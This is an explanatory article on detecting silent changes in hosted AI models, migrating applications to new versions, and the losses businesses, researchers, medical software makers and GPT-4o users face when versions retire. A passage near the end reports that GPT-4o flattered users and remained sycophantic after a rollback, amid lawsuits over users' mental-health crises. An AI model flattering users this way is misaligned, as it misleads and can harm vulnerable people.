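No text-only test could have found the image-encoding bug that OpenAI fixed in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026. If the bug had been there since the models' release, even a test with images would have detected no change until OpenAI fixed it, and that change would have been an improvement.

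OpenAI had fixed a smaller image-encoding bug in GPT-5.4 in March, eight days after releasing that model. It told customers that no action was required, but any customer who had adjusted prompts or thresholds to suit the faulty version still had reason to test again.

### Which tests work on current models

The two cheap tests depend on request settings that some newer models no longer offer. GPT-6 Astra, for example, returns no log probabilities, does not accept a custom temperature, and has no setting that turns off reasoning.

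| Test | What one round requires | Cost of hourly rounds for a year | Usable on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | One token with its log probabilities | $0.14 | No |
| B3IT | 15 single tokens at a temperature near 0 | $2.20 | No |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 full answers | $146 | Yes |

The costs are at GPT-4.1 prices and would be higher on GPT-6 Astra.

Tracking is impossible because the log probabilities are missing. B3IT fails because the tester can't lower the temperature, which also makes it unsuitable for the newer Gemini models that don't accept temperature settings. Reasoning is another obstacle because the first visible word comes after a long passage that may differ on every run. Chauvin and colleagues could not use B3IT on two Amazon endpoints that reasoned without showing the text.

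The researchers found no border inputs on some endpoints that accept temperature 0. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found dozens on Anthropic's own service but none on Amazon Bedrock after nearly 15,000 requests. A tester should therefore search the exact endpoint the application uses. Border inputs found at one provider are somewhat more likely than other prompts to work for the same model at another provider, but they are almost no help with a different model.

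Even an endpoint that offers log probabilities can become more expensive to track. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, although its own service still allowed one.

Model Equality Testing works on GPT-6 Astra because it needs only text and was designed for temperature 1. *Real Money, Fake Models* used it on GPT-5, which suggests that it can work on reasoning models, but detecting a suspected fake is easier than detecting a small update. Reasoning also makes the test more expensive. If each of 250 answers takes 1,000 tokens including the reasoning, one check costs $2.50 at GPT-6.1 Sol's price of $10 per million output tokens. Most companies can afford weekly checks at that price, but hourly checks would cost about $22,000 a year. The same checks would cost more on GPT-6 Astra.

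A regression test, a fixed set of cases with known answers, also still works. It is less sensitive to tiny changes, but it measures something the customer cares about.

### A monitoring routine for a small team

A small team can combine a cheap frequent test, where the endpoint allows one, with a weekly check of real work.

1. **Save a reference when adopting the model.** Choose 25 prompts from real use and collect 20 answers to each over several days, since server load can affect the output. Send them through the same software and system prompt as the application. Include images or long conversations if users send them. Store the settings and the model name returned with each answer, then compare one half of the answers with the other to check that the test stays quiet when nothing has changed.

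2. **Run the cheapest available test every day.** If the endpoint returns log probabilities, request one token an hour and compare each day with both the previous day and the reference. If it doesn't but accepts temperature 0, use five border inputs. On models such as GPT-6 Astra, skip this step.

3. **Watch ordinary traffic.** Plot the average reply length, token use, refusals and formatting errors each day. This costs almost nothing and covers faults in the team's own software as well as the provider's.

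4. **Test full answers and quality once a week.** Collect ten new answers to each of the 25 prompts and compare them with ten from the reference, using Model Equality Testing. Then run about 100 regression cases. With a p-value threshold of 0.01, chance alone should trigger the weekly comparison about once every two years. A threshold of 0.05 would give two or three false alarms a year.

5. **Repeat any alarm with fresh answers before investigating.** If it recurs, check the team's own recent changes first, then the provider's changelog and status page. Run the regression cases several times and read the ones that now fail. For an open-weight model, send the same prompts to another host to see whether the change is limited to one company.

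6. **Act on quality.** If the application works as well as before, note the date and save a new reference. If it works worse, switch to a tested backup and send the provider the exact prompts, the old and new answers, and the times of the requests.

The weekly work costs about $3.50, or roughly $180 a year, at GPT-6.1 Sol's output price and 1,000 tokens per answer. A team with less money should keep the regression cases and drop the statistical comparison, because the comparison can prove a change that doesn't affect the application and so needs no fix.

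## Moving an application to a new version

Developers often replace a retiring model only after it has stopped working. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved open-source projects off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date, and the median change came 39 days after it. Only some of these projects had broken. Two researchers read a sample of the late changes and classed 40% as repairs to a live program. Another 45% looked like planned changes and mentioned no fault. Companies with paying customers may switch earlier, though Kim found no sign that popular projects switched earlier than less popular ones.

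A developer who starts late also loses the chance to run the old and new versions side by side, which most of the procedure below depends on. Anthropic will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027 and recommends Claude Opus 5.5 as its replacement. A team that starts on Monday 7 December could follow this schedule.

| Dates | Step |
|---|---|
| 7–9 December | List every place that uses the old model |
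| 10–11 December | Record a baseline of success, length, cost and speed |
| 14–16 December | Build a test set from real traffic and write the rule for passing |
| 17–18 December | Fix requests the new version rejects, then run both versions |
| 21 December–5 January | Adjust prompts and test again |
| 6–12 January | Send 5% of traffic to the new version and compare |
| 13 January | Switch the remaining traffic |
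| 13–22 January | Keep the old version ready in case of trouble |

### Finding every use of the model

In Kim's data, 94% of the changes were to source code, so most programmers had probably written the model's name directly into the program. About a quarter of the changes affected three or more files. A text search for the old name finds most uses, but it should also cover aliases, configuration files, scheduled jobs and any test that uses the model as a judge.

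OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.4*, a guide for coding agents, recommends matching each use of a model to its prompt, which may be in a separate template. Some prompts may not be in the developer's files, because OpenAI used to store reusable prompts for its customers. It gave them until 30 November 2026 to move the text into their own code.

Billing records reveal uses that a search misses. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and by API key, the password a program sends with each request. If a key still has usage on the old model after the team thinks it has finished the move, some forgotten program is calling that model. The export should cover several months, because a program that produces a quarterly report may call the model only once every three months.

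Some projects send all their requests through a layer of software that can switch between models. Kim concludes that such a layer makes the fix smaller, but the median number of added lines was 20 in projects with a layer and 8 in projects without one. This may be because projects with a layer are larger. They were also about as likely to move late as projects without one (70% against 72%), so being able to switch quickly doesn't help much if nobody is watching the retirement date.

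### Recording a baseline and choosing test cases

The baseline describes how the old version performs in real use. It should include the share of tasks that succeed, tokens and cost per task, response times, and how often the program can't read the model's output. The team has to define success first. For a customer-support assistant, success might mean that the customer got a correct answer without staff stepping in.

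The team builds the test set by drawing requests at random from recent traffic, removing personal details, and storing the old version's answers. Running the old version twice gives the noise baseline, which is the number of flips to expect with no update.

When choosing requests to test a new version, it is better to take one per conversation, because requests from the same conversation are related. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with many questions about each passage and found that the true standard error was about three times the estimate that treated the questions as independent. The test was therefore about as precise as one with a ninth as many unrelated questions. A team can similarly overestimate the precision of its own test if it treats ten messages from one annoyed customer as independent.

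A random sample contains few rare cases, so the team should add some by hand and score them separately. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Tursio did this for a search product that turns plain English into database queries. Tursio chose 110 questions from customers' workloads at three levels of difficulty. It favoured questions that had failed before or that left a step unstated, such as a request for a trend "over time" that doesn't ask for date order.

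The set also needs cases that the old version handles easily. In Ma and colleagues' toxicity study, 63.8% of the newly wrong answers were on texts that had received the same label in all 20 repeated runs.

The old version's answers are a poor standard for judging the new version, because counting every difference as an error penalizes the new version for correcting old mistakes. A person should at least read the cases where the two versions disagree.

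### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the old version succeeds on 92% of cases and the team wants to notice a fall to 89%. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. If each version answers a different random set of cases, each set needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.92 \times 0.08 + 0.89 \times 0.11)}{(0.92 - 0.89)^2} \approx 1{,}500.$$

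The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the two success rates vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small falls take many cases to detect. A fall of 1.5 points would take about 5,600 cases per version.

Running both versions on the same cases usually requires far fewer. With separate sets, one version may get easier cases by luck, but with a shared set that luck affects both versions and largely cancels out. If $b$ is the share of negative flips and $c$ the share of positive flips, the number of shared cases is

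$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left(b + c - (b-c)^2\right)}{(b-c)^2}.$$

Each row of this table describes the same three-point fall.

| Negative flips | Positive flips | Shared cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1% | 7.1% | 1,500 |
| 6.5% | 3.5% | 860 |
| 5% | 2% | 600 |
| 4% | 1% | 430 |

The top row shows the flips to expect if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, in which case testing both on the same cases gains nothing. The more often the versions agree, the fewer cases the team needs, a pattern that *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) also reports for McNemar's test. Miller and Wang recommend paired comparison because it adds precision without requiring more cases. The team can estimate the flip rates from a pilot of 100 cases, but should then round up the total number of cases, since seven flips in 100 give only a very rough estimate.

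A team with too few cases can have each version answer every case several times. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Answering each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the model's average score by a third, and answering six times cuts it by five-ninths. Further repeats can't bring the cut above two-thirds, because they don't add new questions.

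Mistakes by an automated judge raise the number again. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering product that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Three people graded a sample of answers by hand to check how reliable automated judging was. On Verint's own test set, the best judge accepted 90.5% of the correct answers but also 37.5% of the wrong ones.

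A judge with those error rates shrinks every real difference to 0.905 − 0.375 = 0.53 of its size, so a three-point fall looks like 1.6 points. If each version were tested on a separate set of cases, the number needed per version would rise from 1,500 to about 7,700. Casey and colleagues used the human grades to correct the judge's scores and widen the margins of error accordingly. Hand grading is slow, but Verint can reuse the same grades to check other judges.

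### Setting the rule for passing

The team should write its pass rule before it sees any results. A sensible rule for average accuracy is that the new version passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change lies above −3 percentage points. Suppose that on 600 shared cases the old version gets 552 right and the new one 546, with 18 negative flips (cases only the old version gets right) and 12 positive ones. The change is −1 point, with an interval of about −2.8 to +0.8, so the new version passes. With the same percentages on 300 cases, the interval would be about −3.5 to +1.5, and the new version would fail.

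Verint applied a stricter rule, rejecting any model whose interval included a loss in accuracy. This eliminated Google's Gemma 3 27B, although its measured accuracy was slightly higher than the old model's on both test sets. Verint could be this strict because several other models passed. The rule is probably impractical for a team with only one realistic replacement and a small test set.

Some cases must never fail, however high the new version's average score. For example, a support assistant must not reveal another customer's address or tell someone with chest pain to wait until Monday. The team should run each of these cases several times and reject the new version after a single confirmed failure. Even if 50 such cases are run six times each, a version that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 runs. When even a 1% failure rate is too high, ordinary code should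 block the action regardless of what the model writes, for instance by capping refunds.

The rule also needs limits on format, speed and cost. Verint dropped OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models because they didn't reliably produce the XML structure its software reads. It dropped Claude 3.5 Sonnet because its median response took 1.7 to 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for the old model. Verint chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as its main model over Claude Haiku 4.5, the most accurate candidate, because Qwen3-32B was cheaper and available in every region. It chose Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for work with files.

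Finally, the team can set a threshold for each important group of cases, such as one language or one type of request, as Ma and colleagues suggest. If a group has 100 cases and 7% of them flip between right and wrong, chance alone can move the group's score by about five percentage points either way, so a fall of that size is a reason to read the group's failures before making a decision.

### Requests that the new version rejects

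A new version may reject requests that the old one accepted. Anthropic's API used to let programs change three settings that control how randomly the model picks each token: `temperature`; `top_k`, which limits the choice to the $k$ most likely tokens; and `top_p`, which limits it to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an error if a program changes any of the three from its default.

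Anthropic then removed the settings altogether from the API version dated 21 October 2026. Moving to that API version can also break requests to an old model, so it is safer to change the model and the API version on different days. Developers who set the temperature to 0 lose little, because doing so never guaranteed identical outputs, as Anthropic notes in its migration guide for Claude Opus 5.

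Developers who buy access through another company may not notice the same change. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, OpenRouter ignores the three settings instead of returning an error. The program keeps running, and the developer may still believe that the temperature is 0.

OpenAI offers two interfaces for text models, the older Chat Completions and the newer Responses API. GPT-6 Astra answers ordinary questions through either one, but OpenAI requires the Responses API for tool calls. A support assistant that still uses Chat Completions could therefore pass a quick test with a greeting and then fail the first time it has to look up an order. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can call functions through Chat Completions, but only with reasoning switched off. Switching it off may well make their answers worse.

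An update can also change the tools an agent uses. On 17 September 2026, Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent, which writes and runs code, and renamed several of the agent's built-in tools. It gave developers until 5 October to leave the old version.

| Task | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Create a file | `write_file` | `write_to_file` |
| Edit a file | `write_file`, replacing the whole file | `replace_file_content`, replacing chosen lines |
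| Read a file | `read_file` | `view_file` |
| List a folder | `list_files` | `list_dir` |

Developers who let the agent work on Google's machines and read only its final answer just have to change the agent's name, but those who run the tools locally have to rewrite the code that handles them. Security rules that name the old tools also need updating, because a filter that blocks `write_file` will not block `write_to_file`.

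Changes that produce no error are the hardest to notice. Claude Opus 4.8 reasons before answering only if the request enables it, while Opus 5 does so by default. The output limit covers both the reasoning and the answer, so a 500-token limit that suited the old model may now cut replies off mid-sentence. If the developer turns reasoning off, Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text, so the tool never runs.

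### Price, length and speed

As with Gemini 4 Carbon, a task can cost more on a new version even if the price per token stays the same. Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. But Opus 5 divides text into tokens differently and may use up to 35% more tokens for the same text. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs $0.075 on Opus 4.6. With 35% more tokens, the same text costs $0.101 on Opus 5, and 2,000 tokens of reasoning would bring the total to $0.151, about double the cost on Opus 4.6.

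Opus 5.5 is cheaper, at $4 and $20, and uses less reasoning effort by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*. But developers can't turn its reasoning off, so a team used to short, direct replies should measure both cost and response time. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra costs less per task than earlier models, despite a higher price per token, because it writes fewer tokens. The useful figure is therefore the cost per successfully completed task on the team's own cases.

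A new version can also change what users see while the model reasons. Since Opus 4.7, Anthropic's API has omitted the reasoning text unless the developer requests a summary. Without that request, users of a product that used to show the text as it arrived now see a long pause before the answer begins.

### Adjusting prompts

The team should first run the new version with the old prompt, because changing both at once would hide which one caused a difference. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.4 likewise recommends replacing the model's name first and then editing only the prompts that need it.

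Rewriting prompts can help. Tursio's old prompts passed all of the company's tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally, so it left out steps that the older model had inferred, such as sorting results by date. Tursio added the missing rules to its prompts, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test.

A small drop in the pass rate can matter a lot in a product like this, because each search triggers 33 model calls on average. If one call in 1,000 went wrong and spoiled the result, about 3% of searches would fail. Tursio's recovery to a 100% pass rate is weak evidence that it will handle new questions correctly, because its procedure repeats the rewriting until every test passes.

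Verint gained much less from rewriting its prompt. For Nova 2 Lite, it tried Amazon's written advice, Amazon's automatic prompt optimiser, and MIPROv2, a program that searches for better instructions and examples. None of the resulting prompts was clearly better than the old one on both Verint's own test set and HotpotQA, a public question-answering test. One MIPROv2 prompt scored 8 points higher on Verint's set but no higher on HotpotQA, and it made the model decline to answer more often. Amazon's optimiser lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 3.3 points.

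The two results are consistent if rewriting helps mainly when it repairs a known fault. To guard against overfitting, a team can set aside two-thirds of its cases, edit its prompts using only the remaining third, and apply the passing rule to the set-aside cases at the end. Those cases must meet the required sample size on their own, so a team that needs 600 should collect 900.

### Moving real traffic

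Before any customer depends on the new version, the team can send it copies of live requests and discard its replies. The team has to disconnect the new version's tools first, because otherwise both versions may act on the same request and, for example, refund a customer twice.

The next step is to let the new version answer a small share of real requests. Each request goes to only one version, so the comparison loses the advantage of testing both on the same cases. But the old version handles so many requests that its results add little uncertainty. If the new version gets 5% of requests, the team needs about 890 on the new version and roughly 17,000 on the old to detect a fall from 92% to 89%.

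At 3,000 requests a day, 150 go to the new version, and the comparison takes six days if the team knows whether every request succeeded. If the team relies on customer ratings and only a quarter of customers leave one, the comparison takes 24 days and runs past the retirement date in the schedule above. Having staff grade the new version's answers is quicker, with some of the old version's answers mixed in and no labels showing which version wrote each one.

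Each conversation should stay with the version that started it. Anthropic says earlier Claude models can't read Fable 5.1's stored reasoning, so its API drops that reasoning if a program switches back to one of them mid-conversation. Fable 5.2 is stricter about edited conversations, and the API returns an error if a program changes an earlier message and then sends back reasoning from a later one. Developers whose programs shorten old messages to save money should check for this error before switching.

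The team should be able to return to the old version with one setting that restores the old model name, prompt and request format together, since the new prompt may work badly on the old model. They should test this setting before it is needed and decide in advance what would trigger its use, such as one confirmed failure on a case that must never fail, or twice the usual number of unreadable outputs.

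Once the old version retires, a team needs a different model as its fallback. Claude Opus 4.6 would be an easy choice for a team leaving Opus 4.5, but Anthropic guarantees it only until 5 February 2027. Another provider's model doesn't depend on Anthropic's schedule but takes more testing. In Kim's data, 16% of the changes that named a destination added a second provider, and only 8% left the original provider.

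### Fine-tuned models

Some companies fine-tune a provider's model on their own examples, perhaps to sort insurance claims or write in a house style. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of one model, and the adjustments don't work in a model with different weights. When the provider retires the underlying model, the customer's version stops working too. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, for example, will shut down with the originals on 14 January 2027.

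Normally the customer would train a new version on a newer model, but OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages:

- On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model.
- On 2 July, it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to create new fine-tuning jobs.

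Customers can keep using a fine-tuned model until its base model retires, but one fine-tuned from GPT-4.1 on the last possible day would work for just over a week. Customers can't switch to fine-tuning OpenAI's most capable models instead, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists fine-tuning as unsupported.

The cheapest alternative is to put some of the old training examples in a newer model's prompt. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1. Twenty examples of 200 tokens each would add 4,000 input tokens to every request. At Luna's price of $0.10 per million input tokens, that would cost $400 for a million requests, or less with caching. A company that has thousands of examples, or needs behaviour that is hard to describe, may do better to fine-tune an open-weight model. It would have to run that model or pay someone else to, but no provider could force it to retrain.

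A fine-tuned model is also harder to move because some of its instructions are not written in the prompt. The prompt may be only one line long because the model learned the format, tone and exceptions in training. A new model given the same prompt can get the facts right and still get these wrong. Before the shutdown, the team should save its training examples, collect the old model's answers to the full test set, and write down the rules it follows that are not in the prompt.

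Kim's data suggest that moving to a new version takes more work for projects with fine-tuned models. The median project of this kind added 693 lines of code during its move, compared with 6 lines for projects that only sent prompts. Only 62 projects were in the fine-tuned group. In a smaller sample checked by hand, the medians for fine-tuned models and other complex applications ranged from 224 to 411 lines, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it is large either way.

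### How migrations go wrong

The tests may favor the old version if the new version fails many cases but people who read the failed answers, without knowing which version wrote them, find little wrong. For instance, a test may require a phrase that only the old model used. Tursio's old model passed 100% of its tests partly because the company had refined its prompts on that model, so any replacement could only score the same or worse. The remedy is to correct the tests that mark acceptable answers as failures, then score both versions again.

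Prompt instructions written to correct a fault in an earlier version can cause problems in a new one. Many prompts tell the model to check its work because an earlier version was careless. Claude Opus 5 already does this without being told, and Anthropic warns that keeping the instruction makes it check too much. The answers stay correct, but each task takes longer and costs more. GPT-5.6 already writes less than GPT-5.5, so instructions such as "be concise" may make it leave out things the user needs. OpenAI advises removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests. In a sample of its own coding tests, shorter system prompts improved scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66%.

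**The judge changed too.** The new version's scores differ from the old version's, but the old version's stored answers also get different scores when the team grades them again. Verint's judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic retired from its own API in June 2026, two months after Casey and colleagues published their error rates for it. Those rates don't apply to its replacement, but the human grades are still valid, so Verint can use them to measure the new judge's error rates.

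Once the old version is gone, a team with no saved results from it has no baseline for checking a customer's complaint that answers used to be better. Teams that kept their tests in OpenAI's Evals tool risked losing their saved results, because OpenAI set the tool to shut down on 30 November 2026. OpenAI had told them in June to move to another tool, Promptfoo, and teams that didn't copy their tests and results in time may have lost them. A team that has lost the old version can search its logs for real requests and the answers they received, then send the same requests to the new version and compare the answers. It may also find the old model on another cloud service, such as Amazon Bedrock, which sets its own retirement dates.

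Many programs catch errors from the model and show the user something else, such as an apology or a stored example. This had hidden the failure in 14 of 180 genuine migrations that Kim's reviewers checked. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. The signs of a hidden failure are identical replies to different questions and a sudden fall in token use. The program should alert its developers whenever the provider rejects a request, even if users see a polite message.

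## What people lose and gain when a version is replaced

People who start using a model just after an update usually get a better product than the previous year's customers did. The losses fall on people who had adapted to the old version, including businesses that tested a process with it, researchers who published results from it, makers of regulated products, and people who liked how it talked to them.

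### Businesses that validated a process on one version

In mid-September 2026, a developer posting as waldrews asked on Hacker News, "Did Google kill its enterprise workhorse model?" According to Tuffin's *Gemini 4 Argon is for cyber defenders only* (2026), waldrews's company uses Gemini to process millions of cases, some with hundreds of thousands of tokens of documents. The company needed one of Google's larger Pro models, and waldrews expected Google to withdraw Gemini 2.5 Pro in October. The only newer Pro model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was still a preview, so the company couldn't use it for work subject to US restrictions.

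Google had been concentrating on its cheaper Flash line, releasing four models in 106 days while Gemini 3.5 Pro failed to appear (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). In a discussion thread, the developer Waldrews agreed that the new Flash models beat the old Pro models on benchmarks, but found them weaker at applying convoluted rules to very long documents. Other developers in the thread were happier with Flash. One, who was testing carefully while switching to it, had seen some regressions but thought it worked well for the team's cases.

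Tuffin could not find the October date on the Gemini API's deprecations page and suspected that it came from another Google schedule. The date was probably real, because *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 October as the retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an earlier forum thread, *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a customer planning for 17 June also had the problem that the newer models were all previews.

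On 18 September, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before, so that it would have enough capacity for both old workflows and new applications. Those customers could keep using the models for only 74 more days. Google then moved requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the kind of replacement waldrews had argued against.

A stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, arrived in between. But a company that started validating Argon the day it was released would have had only nine weeks before Google switched to Gemini 4 Carbon and the company needed to validate another model.

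These businesses lose evidence. Months of checking may show that a process works on one version, but much of that checking is of little use in judging the next one. If a new version makes a mistake on one more case in 200, a company with two million cases has 10,000 more mistakes to find. The new version may also be worse for a particular job. In another Google forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice*, a customer complained that Google was withdrawing a preview that had done significantly better than the newer one in the team's own tests.

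Being forced to switch models can turn out well, though. Verint found several replacements for Claude 3 Haiku that passed its strict accuracy rule. Some businesses would probably never look for a better model if the old one didn't have an end date.

### Researchers who need to repeat a study

Wolfrath and colleagues searched the abstracts of biomedical papers published from 2022 to March 2026 for the names of language models. They found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models in 5,242 papers. About 78% of the mentions were of commercial models with closed weights. In 42% of cases, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

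The 42% figure is already too low, because Wolfrath and colleagues listed GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as having no retirement date, and OpenAI has since announced that both will shut down in January 2027. The two models account for about 1,440 mentions. If all of those mentions are in papers published less than two years before the shutdown, the share rises to about 58%. Most of them probably are, since 72% of all the mentions date from 2025 or later. The study has the same problem, because it used the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o to extract the model names.

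These figures count studies that nobody will be able to rerun. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) instead reports attempts to rerun studies. The researchers started with 85 articles from two software engineering conferences in 2024, of which 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data, and the researchers got just five to run. They could not fully reproduce the results of any of the five, though two seemed partly reproducible.

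Missing or broken files therefore stopped far more of these attempts than retired models did. But an author can still upload a missing file, while only the provider can bring back a closed model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) compared eight models through a hosting provider, which withdrew four of them a month later. One of the four, `gemma3:12b`, had ranked second. Its weights are open, so another researcher could run it elsewhere, but a different serving stack might give somewhat different results.

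How much it matters that a retired model can't be rerun depends on the claim. If a paper reports that GPT-4 passed a certain exam in 2023, the saved answers are good evidence and a rerun adds little. If it concludes that language models can reliably summarise patient notes, testing a newer model is arguably a better check than repeating the experiment, because a finding that holds only for one retired version isn't much use to a hospital. The loss is more serious when a reader suspects an error and wants to rerun the prompts, or when a researcher wants to compare versions over many years.

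### Makers of medical software

A company that sells medical software may need permission to change its model. Under US rules, the maker of a device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared must notify the agency again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Replacing the language model that produces the device's main output would often be such a change. The FDA aims to decide on these notifications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. A maker that relied on Anthropic's minimum notice of 60 days could lose its old model before the FDA had ruled on the new one, even if it notified the FDA on the first day.

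US law has offered a partial way around this since 2022. The maker can submit a plan that describes each future change, how the maker will test it and what effects it could have. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without another submission. This suits a company that retrains its own model. It is harder to use with another company's closed model, because the maker can't describe in advance what the provider will change, and the provider may not disclose it afterwards. A plan could instead list the tests that any successor must pass, if the FDA accepted that as specific enough.

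For a regulated product, rerouting requests to a different model is worse than shutting the old model down, because the software may keep giving patients results from a version that nobody has reviewed. After a shutdown, the software stops working and the maker soon finds out. Makers can avoid rerouting by running open weights themselves, which Wolfrath and colleagues recommend for work that supports regulatory submissions.

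Keeping an old version can also harm patients. If a newer model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, each month of testing and review keeps the worse one in use.

### People attached to GPT-4o

#### The first removal, August 2025

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI began removing GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT that day. Willison explained in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that the old models disappeared with no notice period as soon as an account got GPT-5. Old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. One aim was to replace a confusing menu of models with automatic selection.

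After a day of angry posts, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and they had it by 12 August. He wrote that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on in their work had been "a mistake", according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. In an interview covered by Fortune (2025), he said the company had learned what it means to upgrade hundreds of millions of people in one day. He also promised "plenty of notice" before retiring any model in future.

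In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, even if the user had selected the restored GPT-4o.

#### The second removal, February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users only 15 days' notice. OpenAI's reasons were that most people had moved to GPT-5.2, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models let it focus on the ones most people use. It also said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm.

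The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o because it is a share of all users, and only paying subscribers could choose the model. They also had to select it in a submenu for each new chat. Even so, 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek news outlet To Vima.

People briefed on the decision told the same newspaper that OpenAI officials had found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and wanted to move users to safer models, a reason OpenAI left out of its announcement. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. A support group, the Human Line Project, said that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had collected involved GPT-4o.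 That count is weak evidence by itself, since the default model would appear in many cases even if it were no more dangerous than others. But OpenAI had already withdrawn one GPT-4o update for flattering users, and the version it went back to was still sycophantic, according to the newspaper's report.

By contrast, Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the newspaper that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against retiring the model.

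Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use older snapshots through the API, but not the version ChatGPT users had known. OpenAI removed the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` on 17 February and never released a dated snapshot of that version, as Wu notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). The most recent fixed snapshot was from November 2024.

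#### What users said they had lost

Two researchers have studied the protests through their hashtag, #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users had given their version of GPT-4o a name, and one wrote that without the model "he's not Rui". Another user had worked with it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow.

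Lai also argues that taking away the choice helped turn private disappointment into protest. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% contained demands for rights or a say in the decision, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Lai treats this as suggestive because the sample is so small.

Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and had GPT-4o mini classify them. About 23,000 included a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each of these could fall into up to two categories.

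| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public interest or ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

Only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another service. Wu takes this to mean that users were disputing the replacement itself and had little interest in how to manage it.

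Neither Lai's study nor Wu's shows what ordinary ChatGPT users thought, because people who post under #keep4o want to keep GPT-4o. The posts also came from fairly few accounts, 381 in Lai's sample and 6,270 in Wu's. The posts are better evidence of why some people cared so much than of how many did.

#### Whether newer models lost their empathy

Many protesters described the newer models as cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They ran each conversation five times on three OpenAI models, and an AI judge scored the 2,100 replies.

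| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
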